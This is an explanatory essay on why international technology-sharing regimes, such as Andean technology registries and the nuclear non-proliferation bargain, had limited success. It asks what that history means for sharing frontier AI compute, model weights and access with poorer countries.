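# Why international technology-sharing regimes failed, and what that means for global access to frontier AI

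## Technology transfer, and what it would mean to share frontier AI

Technology transfer means passing on the knowledge needed to make a product, run a process or provide a service. Merely selling goods does not count. Since the 1950s the governments of poorer countries have tried to secure it through treaties, codes of conduct and international funds, because most of the technology they wanted belonged to firms in a few rich countries. They now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a handful of companies in the United States and China develop these models. Can agreements between states spread an important technology that a few firms in a few countries hold?

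A country that imports a thousand tractors can plough more land but may be no closer to making one. Negotiators at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) made this distinction in the *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985), which excludes "the mere sale or mere lease of goods". *Encouraging International Technology Transfer* (Maskus, 2004), a paper for the same organisation, adds that the recipient must learn the technology and absorb it into its own production. A transfer can therefore fail even when the owner is entirely willing, if the recipient has too little absorptive capacity, which is the skills, firms and institutions needed to use, adapt and improve imported technology.

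### How technology crosses borders

The simplest channel is trade in machinery. A new loom raises output as soon as a factory puts it to work, whether or not anyone there understands its design. A licence goes further, giving one party a contractual right to use another's patented or secret technology on stated terms, usually with some technical instruction. The terms may include restrictive practices, such as a ban on exporting the product or on doing one's own research. A company can also invest directly by building or buying a plant abroad, where it uses its own methods and keeps control of them. In a joint venture, it works with a local partner, who can observe those methods more closely.

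Technology also moves with people. Maskus notes that many technologies can be transferred abroad at reasonable cost only if engineers and technicians spend time on site, and he thinks study abroad may be a particularly lasting form of transfer. Some technology spreads without payment to its owner, when rivals take a product apart or employees leave to start their own firms.

In the last decades of the twentieth century, most of this technology transfer took place between rich countries. By Maskus's figures, the high-income members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, earned about $71 billion in royalties from high-income countries in 2001 and about $20 million from low-income ones. Royalty statistics miss what multinationals pass to their own subsidiaries, but low-income countries also received a small and shrinking share of these members' high-technology exports, which fell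 from 3.5% in 1970 to 1.5% in 2001, and of their direct investment, which fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. These figures alone cannot show whether owners withhold technology from poor countries or whether poor countries have few firms able to use it. Maskus leans towards the second explanation. He thinks countries with a bad investment climate and little absorptive capacity will receive little technology under any circumstances.

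### Why a patent is seldom enough

A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right for a limited time in return for publishing how the invention works. The right itself can help technology spread. Buyers want to inspect an idea before paying for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. A patent lets the seller show the invention safely, because the buyer still needs permission to use it.

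Publication often falls short as a free channel for technology transfer, and the legal scholar Lee (2023) explains why in *An Organizational Theory of International Technology Transfer*. Inventors leave out much of their know-how, the practical knowledge that people usually learn from others who already have it, because they cannot put it into words. They leave out more because writing it down takes time, and because they benefit from disclosing as little as the patent office will accept, while the examiner can hardly tell what is missing. The law also requires only a basic working version of the invention, which may be far from one that a factory can mass-produce.

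In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser. As he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the journals carried very good instructions, but nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. People who built from the circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

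This is awkward for treaty negotiators, because legal rights are the part of a technology that governments can most easily hand out. A government can issue a compulsory licence to let a local firm use a patent without the owner's consent, but Maskus warns that the firm may still not get the know-how. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Transfer of ‘know-how’* raises the same problem. Lee goes further, arguing that neither stronger nor weaker patents will be enough to transfer many technologies. In his view, the knowledge travels through multinational firms, joint ventures, and long, close contracts between companies, which keep people working together.

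Ordinary contracts may work better than that suggests. Arora (1996), in *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, uses Indian data to argue that separate firms can trade know-how if the seller bundles it with other inputs the buyer needs, because a contract for the inputs is easier to enforce than a promise to teach. But Lee's organisations and Arora's bundles both work best with a willing supplier, and that supplier is usually a company, whereas the parties to a treaty are states.

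### The negotiating groups

At the United Nations, governments argued about all this in blocs. Seventy-seven developing countries formed the Group of 77 at the first UNCTAD conference, in Geneva in 1964, and it kept the name as it grew past 130 members. Group B consisted of the developed market economies, nearly the same countries as the OECD. Group D, led by the Soviet Union, consisted of the socialist states of Eastern Europe. According to a history by UNCTAD's own secretariat (UNCTAD, 2006), Group D regularly denounced Group B and gave the Group of 77 token support. This was easy for Group D, because the developing countries addressed their demands mainly to their trading partners in the West. China stayed nominally outside the blocs and often sympathised with the Group of 77.

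Every state had one vote, so the Group of 77 could outvote the other blocs on almost any question. But winning a vote did not oblige companies in industrialized countries to share their know-how. The developing countries needed Group B's agreement for that, and the bloc system made agreement harder to reach because each bloc settled its position internally first. The Group of 77 held together by putting every member's main interest into one platform, while Group B rarely went beyond what all its members would accept. As a result, the Group of 77 tended to ask for much more than Group B offered. The Nordic countries sometimes acted as go-betweens.

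Developing countries made their broadest demands in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974), which called for full national control over natural resources, fairer prices for raw materials, and supervision of multinational companies. The accompanying programme of action called for a code of conduct for technology transfer suited to conditions in developing countries, access to modern technology on better terms, and more help with their own research.

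### What there is to share in frontier AI

Frontier AI has several parts, so one country could not hand it to another as a single object. A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips over a long period to process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. The computing power used for training and running models is called compute. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access, which is use of the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

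| Input | Who holds it | Can the supplier take it back? | Does one user's share reduce another's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Mostly large American cloud companies; local utilities supply the power | Rented chips, yes; chips sold outright, hardly, though the supplier can refuse replacements | Yes |
| Data | Much is on the open web; publishers, platforms and governments hold the rest | Hardly, after the recipient has a copy | No |
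| Skilled staff | The people themselves, and for now their employers | Visiting experts can go home; what they taught stays | Yes for their time, no for what they teach |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight | Hardly, after the recipient has a copy | No |
| Hosted access | The developer and its cloud supplier | Yes, at any moment | Yes, since every answer uses compute |

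Compute is the easiest of these to count. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Two of the leading developers therefore rely on contracts that those companies could decline to renew, so this kind of dependence is not limited to poor countries.

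At the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia that is commonly used as a unit of computing power. Its computing capacity came to 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, up from about 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier and enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A country given that many chips could make little use of them without a matching supply of electricity.

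Most of the hardware is also in a few places. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Moving some of them abroad would not by itself give the host countries control over them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a host government has a legal claim over a data centre on its territory, but its real power to compel access or restrict use depends on enforcement, existing international agreements and whether the operating company cooperates.

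A chip that a country has bought outright is safer, since nobody can easily repossess it, but it ages. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the H100 as its standard chip and notes that the H100 is nearing the end of its life. A supplier can therefore end the arrangement by stopping sales, or its government can block them with an export control, a law requiring official permission before specified goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners.

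It is less clear than the table suggests that giving compute to one user takes it from another. A chip can do only one job at a time, but Epoch AI finds that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a modest pool for poorer countries need not reduce frontier training today. Epoch also thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, and if they do, providing the same pool would require a bigger sacrifice.

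Weights, by contrast, are a file, and copying them for one user leaves everyone else's copy intact. They also fit the old definition of technology transfer awkwardly, because a blueprint still needs a factory, while weights are a finished product that needs only a machine to run on. But they don't include the training data, methods or failed experiments behind them, so a recipient can run the model without learning how to make the next one. The developer's staff have that knowledge. Lee observes that cutting-edge technologies often involve a great deal of unwritten know-how at first, and somewhat less as a field matures. If AI follows this pattern, documents help least at the frontier, and experienced people, whose time is scarce, help most.

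Poorer countries can be suppliers of data rather than recipients. Any well-equipped developer can collect the public web, but a country's medical records, court decisions or recordings in its smaller languages may exist nowhere else. A poorer country can bargain with such data, though it may lose that leverage once it hands over a copy.

### Three meanings of access

"Access to AI" can mean using a hosted model, running and adapting a model, or training one. *AI Sovereignty* likens training to designing and prototyping new aircraft. To stretch the comparison, running and adapting a model is like operating and refitting a plane one already has, and using a hosted model is like buying a ticket.

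Using a model requires the least of the recipient: a connection, money for the fees, and people who know what to do with the answers. A hospital or a ministry may want nothing more. But the recipient never holds the technology itself, so by the strict definition this is not technology transfer. The arrangement is closer to a lease, and the supplier can raise the price or end the service.

To run and adapt a model, a recipient needs the weights and suitable hardware. It can then adjust the model with its own data and keep that data in the country. If it also owns the hardware, no foreign company can switch the model off. But it has to find chips, electricity and competent engineers, and its model will fall behind as frontier models improve.

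Training requires every input at once, and very few countries have them all. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers' count of 32 countries with suitable data centres. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart of Oxford figures, puts the total at 33 and adds that only 24 have compute relevant to training advanced models. The compute used for frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's database of notable models in August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total.

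The three meanings are easy to confuse in a negotiation, because all of them can be described as capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to use or build advanced AI from a few countries to many. Benefit sharing, the term for deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from a technology, is similarly loose. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide it into sharing resources, access and financial proceeds. They warn that some arrangements could create dependencies that the leading AI states might use to influence the recipients. That risk applies fully to a cheap subscription and much less to a downloaded model, though the model's new owner may still have to rent the chips to run it.

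Few governments need the same arrangement for every use of AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) places national control over AI on a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers, and considers data, compute, models and norms separately. A finance ministry might reasonably run an open-weight model on its own machines for tax records and pay a foreign company for access to a hosted model for translation.

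## Dependency theory and national controls on foreign technology, 1961 to the 1990s

In 1961 Brazil persuaded the UN General Assembly to order a study of how patents affected poorer countries. Many Latin American economists complained more broadly that foreign technology was expensive and came with conditions that kept the buyer dependent on the seller. Over the next fifteen years several governments acted on this complaint by making companies submit their technology contracts for official approval.

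### The dependency argument

Dependency theory began with an argument about trade. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who later became UNCTAD's first secretary-general, made it in a report that the United Nations published in English in 1950. He divided the world into an industrial centre and a periphery that exported food and raw materials. He argued that when factories at the centre became more productive, their owners and organised workers kept the gains as higher profits and wages, while most of the gains from more productive farms and mines on the periphery went to their customers as lower prices. He concluded that the periphery had to industrialise. His evidence was British trade figures, in which the price of raw materials relative to manufactures fell by more than a third between the late 1870s and the late 1930s. Critics replied that the import prices included shipping, which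 had become much cheaper, and that manufactured goods had improved.

Hans Singer, an economist at the UN, published a similar argument in the same year and applied it to foreign investment. He thought that foreign-owned mines and plantations were part of the poor country's economy only geographically. The skills and further inventions they produced mostly benefited the investors' own countries.

By the 1960s Latin America had car plants and drug factories, many of them foreign-owned. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, first published in Spanish in 1969, the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto argued that an economy could industrialise and remain dependent, because its factories still needed machinery and technology from the centre. Some local business owners and officials benefited from alliances with foreign companies, so a government that wanted better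 terms from those companies could expect resistance at home.

Constantine Vaitsos was an economist who worked for the Colombian government and then for the Andean Pact, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. He studied how companies in such countries bought technology. Arrow's information paradox is a problem for sellers, but Vaitsos (1971), in *Opciones estratégicas en la comercialización de tecnología*, treated it as a weakness of the buyer. To judge a price, the buyer needs to know what the technology can do, and that knowledge may be exactly what the seller is charging for. A company can drive a truck before buying it, but largely has to take the seller's word for what an unfamiliar chemical process can do.

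The costs on each side are little help in working out a fair price. By Vaitsos's estimate, an owner who already has a process can usually adapt it for one more factory for tens of thousands of dollars at most. A buyer might spend millions trying to develop an equivalent, and might still fail. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so in his view bargaining power alone determines the price. This leaves out the original research, which somebody has to pay for, though sales in a market as small as Bolivia's can seldom have decided whether anyone undertook it.

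Suppliers also usually sold know-how in a package with machinery, ingredients and loans, so that no part had a competitive price of its own. The Junta del Acuerdo de Cartagena, the Andean Pact's secretariat, described this practice in *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971), drawing on Vaitsos's research. The Junta disliked the word "transfer" because technology was being sold, just as copper was. In a sample of foreign subsidiaries in Chile, half either had a monopoly or shared the market with one rival. High tariffs protected such companies from imports, and they could pass the inflated price of a package on to their customers.

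The Junta's own figures, however, show that the petrochemical market had plenty of sellers. During the years when developing countries were most likely to buy a technology, its original producers sold only 1% of the licences, while rival producers sold 52% and engineering firms 47%. Buyers were weak partly because they did not search for alternatives, but searching required engineers who knew what to ask for, and such engineers were scarce.

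### How a profit can leave without appearing

A transfer price is the price that one part of a company charges another. Murray (1981), in *Multinationals Beyond the Market*, estimated that about a third of international trade took place within multinational companies, which can set these prices to suit themselves.

Suppose a foreign company owns all of a subsidiary that sells $10 million of medicine a year. The subsidiary buys its active ingredients from the parent for $4 million, although they would cost $2 million on the world market. It also pays the parent a royalty of 5% of sales.

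| $ million a year | With ingredients at world prices and no royalty | As the subsidiary reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Local wages and other local costs | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Ingredients from the parent | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Royalty to the parent | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Profit declared locally | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Local profit tax at 30% | 0.81 | 0.06 |

The tax office sees a business with a profit margin of 2%. The royalty may be a reasonable payment for know-how, but the subsidiary's accounts do not identify the extra $2 million it pays for ingredients, which is ten times its declared profit. If the government halves the royalty rate, the parent can charge $250,000 more for ingredients and lose nothing.

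### What Vaitsos measured

Vaitsos looked for such hidden payments in Colombia. He defined overpricing as the percentage by which the price an importer paid exceeded the price of the same product on other markets. In the invented example, it is 100%. The work took more than two and a half person-years and started from a sample of over 800 products.

The most striking results came from the drug industry. Vaitsos (1972), in *Considerations on Technological Requirements in Developing Countries*, reported average overpricing of 155% for 17 foreign-owned subsidiaries and 19% for Colombian-owned firms. He also calculated that declared profits made up 3.4% of what the parent companies earned from the subsidiaries, while royalties made up 14.0% and overpricing 82.6%.

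In rubber, foreign subsidiaries overpaid by 40% on average, while Colombian firms did not overpay at all. In chemicals, foreign subsidiaries overpaid by 25.5% on average and Colombian firms by 22.2%. In electronics, the ranges for the two groups largely overlapped. A Colombian-owned firm had no parent abroad to send hidden profits to, so if it overpaid, the likelier reasons are that its licence tied it to one supplier or that it had not compared prices. The figures for drugs and rubber therefore suggest that companies were shifting profits, while those for chemicals suggest weak bargaining.

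Vaitsos did not think that tax was the main motive for overpricing. A subsidiary that looked barely profitable was less likely to attract competitors or complaints in newspapers, and it could cite its high costs to argue for a high tariff. In one case he collected, a paper company asked to import used machinery that it valued at $1.2 million, and officials found that the same machinery would cost at most $800,000 new.

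The drug sample was substantial but far from complete, covering about a quarter of the imports of firms that made up some 40% of the industry. The Junta conceded that the method worked only for standardised products and was probably meaningless for goods that differed from one maker to the next. A drug company also has to recover its research costs, so a price above that of the cheapest copy is not necessarily a disguised profit. According to the review essay *Horizons for Research on International Business in Developing Nations*, Raymond Vernon, an American scholar of multinational companies, spent five pages of a book arguing that the Colombian findings were atypical. The differences between industries give his argument some support. Drugs were an extreme case, and it would be a mistake to apply the 155% figure to foreign investment in general.

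Researchers examined 451 technology contracts from the five Andean countries. Of the 409 that contained information about exports, 317 (78%) banned exports altogether. Such bans let a seller divide the world into separate markets and charge each buyer as much as it would pay. Export restrictions were more common in contracts with locally owned firms (92%) than with wholly foreign-owned subsidiaries (79%), presumably because a parent company can simply tell its subsidiary not to export. Some Colombian textile makers already exported other goods worldwide but could not export what they made with foreign technology. These bans applied while the five governments were trying to build a common market.

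### Decision 24 and the national registries

Colombia had a committee to review royalty contracts by the late 1960s. In 1968 none of its five members had studied finance beyond a couple of basic accounting courses, as Vaitsos (1973) recalled, yet their negotiations that year cut the country's royalty payments by about $6 million. The committee had more bargaining power than a small Colombian company in need of a licence, because it could refuse the government approval that foreign sellers needed to reach the Colombian market. Over the period to mid-1971, by the Junta's figures, the committee reduced royalties by about 40%, or $8 million a year, as much as all of Chile reported paying for technology.

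In December 1970 the Andean Pact extended this kind of review to all its members. The Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decisión 24* (1970) required each government to examine every contract for foreign technology and estimate what the technology would contribute. The contract had to value each part of the package separately. Governments could not approve terms that fixed the buyer's resale prices, limited its output, barred it from using competing technologies or required it to hand over its own improvements. They could accept a requirement to buy materials from a particular source only in exceptional cases and only at normal world prices. They could sometimes accept an export ban, but never one that covered trade within the bloc.

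A foreign-owned subsidiary could not pay royalties to its parent, and foreign investors could normally take home annual profits of no more than 14% of their investment. New foreign companies in Chile, Colombia and Peru had to sell a majority of their shares to local investors within fifteen years, or a little over twenty in Bolivia and Ecuador, the poorest members. Existing companies had to do the same if they wanted tariff-free trade within the bloc. Companies that exported at least 80% of their output outside the bloc were exempt.

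Vaitsos's own work shows a weakness in these rules. He had observed that companies respond to a limit on profits by taking more money out as royalties. Decision 24 limited profits and also barred royalties to parent companies, so the obvious remaining way to take money out was to overcharge subsidiaries for imported inputs. The governments promised to monitor those prices and share information about contracts, but this was the hardest rule to enforce, because a royalty rate can be checked by reading the contract, while the Colombian study of prices had taken years.

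Other large developing countries built similar systems. In 1972 Mexico passed a law setting up a registry that could reject a contract if the price was excessive, the technology was already freely available in the country, or the seller restricted exports or research. Unregistered contracts had no legal force. Brazil had barred subsidiaries from paying royalties to their controlling parents in 1962, and in the 1970s its industrial property institute began examining technology contracts. India reviewed foreign collaborations case by case, generally held royalties to about 5% of sales, and kept lists of industries in which it considered foreign technology unnecessary. In 1973 it passed a law that pressed most foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian businesses to 40%.

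UNCTAD's 1972 conference in Santiago encouraged developing countries to register and negotiate technology contracts, according to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*. The United States rejected a proposal that rich countries give their own companies incentives to speed up technology transfer. Early drafts of the UN code of conduct later drew most of their banned practices from the national laws.

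### What the controls achieved

The controls made some contracts cheaper and less restrictive. In the contracts it reviewed in late 1970 and early 1971, the Colombian committee removed all the export bans and 90% of the clauses that required the buyer to get materials from the seller. According to the review essay, Vaitsos's research led to substantial savings for Colombia and changed how the international drug industry set its prices.

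Some of the gains existed only in the written contracts. The Junta acknowledged that a parent company could continue a practice after officials had removed it from the contract, and that a foreign seller and a local buyer sometimes made a separate "gentlemen's agreement". A local firm might well agree to this if it wanted the technology more than the government's protection. In Colombia at the end of the 1970s, the rules also applied only to private companies, though state enterprises were the big buyers of technology.

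The controls also drove away foreign suppliers. Coca-Cola left India in 1977 and IBM in 1978, both after disputes over the demand that they give up majority ownership. Chile's military government took the country out of the Andean Pact in 1976 because it wanted more foreign investment than Decision 24 allowed. The companies that never applied are harder to count than the royalties saved, because governments have no record of licences that nobody offered them.

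By the late 1980s most of these governments were loosening their rules. Experts whom UNCTAD invited to Geneva in 1987 attributed the change partly to heavy foreign debt, slow growth and low investment. The Andean countries replaced Decision 24 in 1987 (Andean Group, *Commission Decision 220 Replacing Decision 24*, 1988) and replaced its successor in 1991. The preamble to the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decisión 291* (1991) quotes the members' presidents welcoming a common search for efficiency and competitiveness. Also in 1991, Mexico abolished its registry law, India began approving many technology agreements automatically, and Brazil lifted its ban on royalties to parent companies.

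The timing of governments' move away from the controls does not by itself show whether the controls had failed. Governments that had run out of foreign currency needed investors whether or not the old rules had worked, and their creditors favoured open markets. They also kept some rules. Under *Decreto 2561 de 1991* (1991), Colombian companies still had to register their technology contracts before they could pay royalties. *Transferencia de tecnología y decisión andina 486* (2023) condemns the wider change as an abrupt and indiscriminate opening that led to serious inequality.

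A more basic problem is that a registry can improve the terms of a purchase without the buyer learning anything. To address this, Decision 24 called for tax benefits for local research, preference for local technology in government purchasing, and a continuous search of the world market for alternatives. But these measures needed money and engineers, which made them harder to carry out than striking clauses from contracts, which an official could do alone.

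### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan had also controlled technology imports. From 1950 its companies needed official permission to spend foreign currency on foreign licences, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) used this power to bargain. Chalmers Johnson's 1982 history of the ministry describes how IBM was allowed to manufacture in Japan only after it agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors for a royalty of no more than 5%. Officials sometimes chose badly. In 1953 they were reluctant to release the $25,000 that a small company, which later became Sony, needed for a licence to make transistors, and the company had to wait for approval.

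On paper, Japan's controls looked much like Colombia's, but the Japanese government was bargaining on behalf of IBM's domestic competitors, which already had engineers who could turn a patent licence into a computer. Japan's market was also large enough for IBM to accept terms it disliked.

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, so doing its own research also helps it learn from others. This ability is absorptive capacity at the level of a single company. If Vaitsos's buyer has its own chemists, it can judge a chemical process before paying for it, and it has a credible alternative if the price is too high.

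South Korea started from a weaker position than Japan. Until the late 1970s, its government restricted royalties and the length of licences, and it preferred foreign loans and imported machinery to foreign ownership. Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar, traced how companies used the technology they bought. When Hyundai set out to build its own car in the 1970s, it approached 26 firms in five countries and bought the parts of the technology separately, including a body design from Italy and an engine from Mitsubishi in Japan. It also hired experienced British engineers. Mitsubishi later declined to share its newest engine, so Hyundai spent years developing its own with help from a British engineering consultancy and began selling it in 1991.

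Hyundai itself had broken up the package and searched for alternatives, tasks that Decision 24 assigned to officials. Kim attributed its success to its staff's existing knowledge and how hard they worked to learn, which managers encouraged by setting deadlines that seemed impossible. South Korea's research spending also rose from less than half a percent of national income around 1970 to more than 2% in the mid-1990s, a level that no Latin American country approached.

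China had more to bargain with than either of them. From the 1980s its officials spoke openly of trading access to its market for technology, and foreign carmakers could build cars there only through joint ventures in which they held at most half the shares. Research on the results is divided. Jie Bai and colleagues compared the quality of car models and found that Chinese carmakers tended to become good at the same things as their foreign partners, as workers and parts suppliers carried knowledge between them. Knowledge also spread to Chinese carmakers without foreign partners, so they concluded that the joint-venture rule was not necessary for this. Sabrina Howell found that Chinese firms with foreign partners responded less well to stricter fuel-economy standards in 2009 than those without, which suggests that steady income from their partners' models had weakened their reason to develop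 their own.

China did better with high-speed trains. In 2004 the railway ministry, the only customer for a huge order, required foreign bidders to transfer technology to Chinese train makers, which had decades of engineering experience. Siemens lost the first round after holding out for a high price and bid much lower the next year. Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott modelled China's technology-transfer policy across the whole economy and estimated that it had a significant effect on innovation and welfare worldwide. In their model, the gains went to China, partly at the expense of the countries that supplied the technology.

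Economists who favour open markets draw a different lesson from East Asia. The World Bank's 1993 report *The East Asian Miracle* attributed most of the region's growth to stable public finances, good schools and openness to exports, and found that promoting particular industries had generally not worked. On this reading, the controls on technology made at best a minor contribution. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden argued that the South Korean state had been essential because it attached conditions to its help. Companies received cheap credit and protection but had to meet targets, above all for exports, and the government stopped supporting those that performed badly.

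Amsden's account better explains why similar controls had such different results. A Korean company that sold abroad had to master its technology because foreign customers would not pay extra for poor work, while an Andean company protected by a high tariff could use the same technology badly and charge more. The World Bank's reading is also plausible, because schooling and export pressure might have produced much of the learning without any limit on royalties. In both accounts, success depends heavily on the country's own capabilities. Peter Evans, who studied Brazil's industrial growth in the 1970s, likewise thought that only a handful of developing countries had a capable enough state, strong enough local companies, and a market or natural resources that foreign firms wanted. Bolivia could copy Japan's approval rules, but a foreign supplier who disliked them could leave without losing much.

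## Nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards, from 1953

The governments behind Decision 24 could offer foreign companies little except access to small markets. In nuclear energy, even a small country could offer a promise not to build a bomb, which the owners of the technology badly wanted. Governments also owned or closely controlled much of the technology, so they could share it without persuading a private company. Proposals for an international AI agency often take this bargain as their model.

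### Eisenhower's bank of uranium

By 1953 the United States had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) warned that the knowledge held by several nations would eventually spread to others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the main nuclear powers give an international agency uranium and other fissionable material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles. The agency would store it and allocate it for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity for countries short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but he thought the plan could start without worldwide inspection, which the rival powers could not agree on.

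Eighty-two states took part in the conference on the statute of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and seventy signed the statute in October 1956. All the participants supported the final text. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, considered this unanimity remarkable given the subject.

The IAEA's Statute kept Eisenhower's idea of a bank of nuclear material but let each member decide how much to contribute. A government that wanted a reactor could apply to the agency, whose board would consider the project's feasibility, whether the applicant could get help elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. The applicant had to promise not to use the help for any military purpose and to admit inspectors. If it broke these promises, the board could stop the assistance, ask for the materials back and report the country to the UN Security Council.

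The bank hardly operated. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 but preferred to supply other countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and win orders for American companies. Other suppliers did the same. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, and finds that suppliers mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little about whom they helped.

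The agency itself turned to smaller projects, such as training physicists, equipping cancer clinics and breeding hardier crops. This work, called technical cooperation, depends mostly on voluntary contributions, whereas the Statute requires members to share the cost of the agency's staff and safeguards according to a fixed scale. In the early 2020s the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund was about €90 million a year. That is €600,000 for each of roughly 150 countries and territories, while a single large power reactor costs several billion. In the *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for a higher target and for money for projects that were still unfunded.

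### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and turned the exchange into a general bargain. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

| Article | Who makes the promise | The promise |
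|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | All other parties | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other parties | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III | All parties | To export nuclear material, and the equipment for making it, to other states only under safeguards |
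| IV | All parties | To "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses |

All parties also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The treaty defines the duties of states without weapons much more exactly than the duty to share technology. A state that joins must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by a fixed date and bring it into force within eighteen months. Article IV, which contains the duty to share, sets no quantity, price or deadline and names no supplier, so a country that receives no technology cannot accuse any particular state of breaking it.

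Safeguards resemble an audit. The government reports how much nuclear material each site holds, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This works well at most power reactors, where fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count and seal. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure the flow to within 1%. The calculation could be off by 80 kilograms even if no plutonium had been stolen, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals help inspectors notice a theft too small to show up in the figures.

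Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most reactor fuel 3% to 5%, and weapons material about 90%. Reaching 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. A country that can make its own reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs to make a bomb, and could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice.

The audit also covers only what inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

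### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement with Canada was older than the IAEA and gave the agency's inspectors no access. India had not broken the NPT either, because it had never joined. The claim of a peaceful explosion was less strange then than it sounds now, since Article V of the treaty provides for sharing the benefits of such explosions.

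Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on common export rules, and their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They were also worried about sales to countries other than India. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany was selling Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Korean and Pakistani sales collapsed under American pressure. West Germany, which considered nuclear exports vital to its economy, refused to cancel its deal with Brazil.

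The German sale nevertheless delivered little. Brazil planned eight reactors and finished the first in 2000. The enrichment method it bought never worked commercially, and its navy developed a different one at home.

In its first published guidelines, in 1978, the group asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, whether or not they belonged to the NPT. In 2011 the group listed conditions that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet. Even when a buyer met them, suppliers of enrichment plants were to avoid passing on the knowledge needed to design and build the plants, so such a sale would transfer little technology.

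None of these rules are in the treaty. The group, which now has 48 member governments, adopts them by consensus in private, and each member applies them through its own export controls. Many countries that depend on the rules had no part in writing them. The Non-Aligned Movement objects to such "non inclusive" regimes and says every state has a sovereign right to develop the full fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. It argues that interpreting the treaty to block peaceful transfers violates the treaty's purpose.

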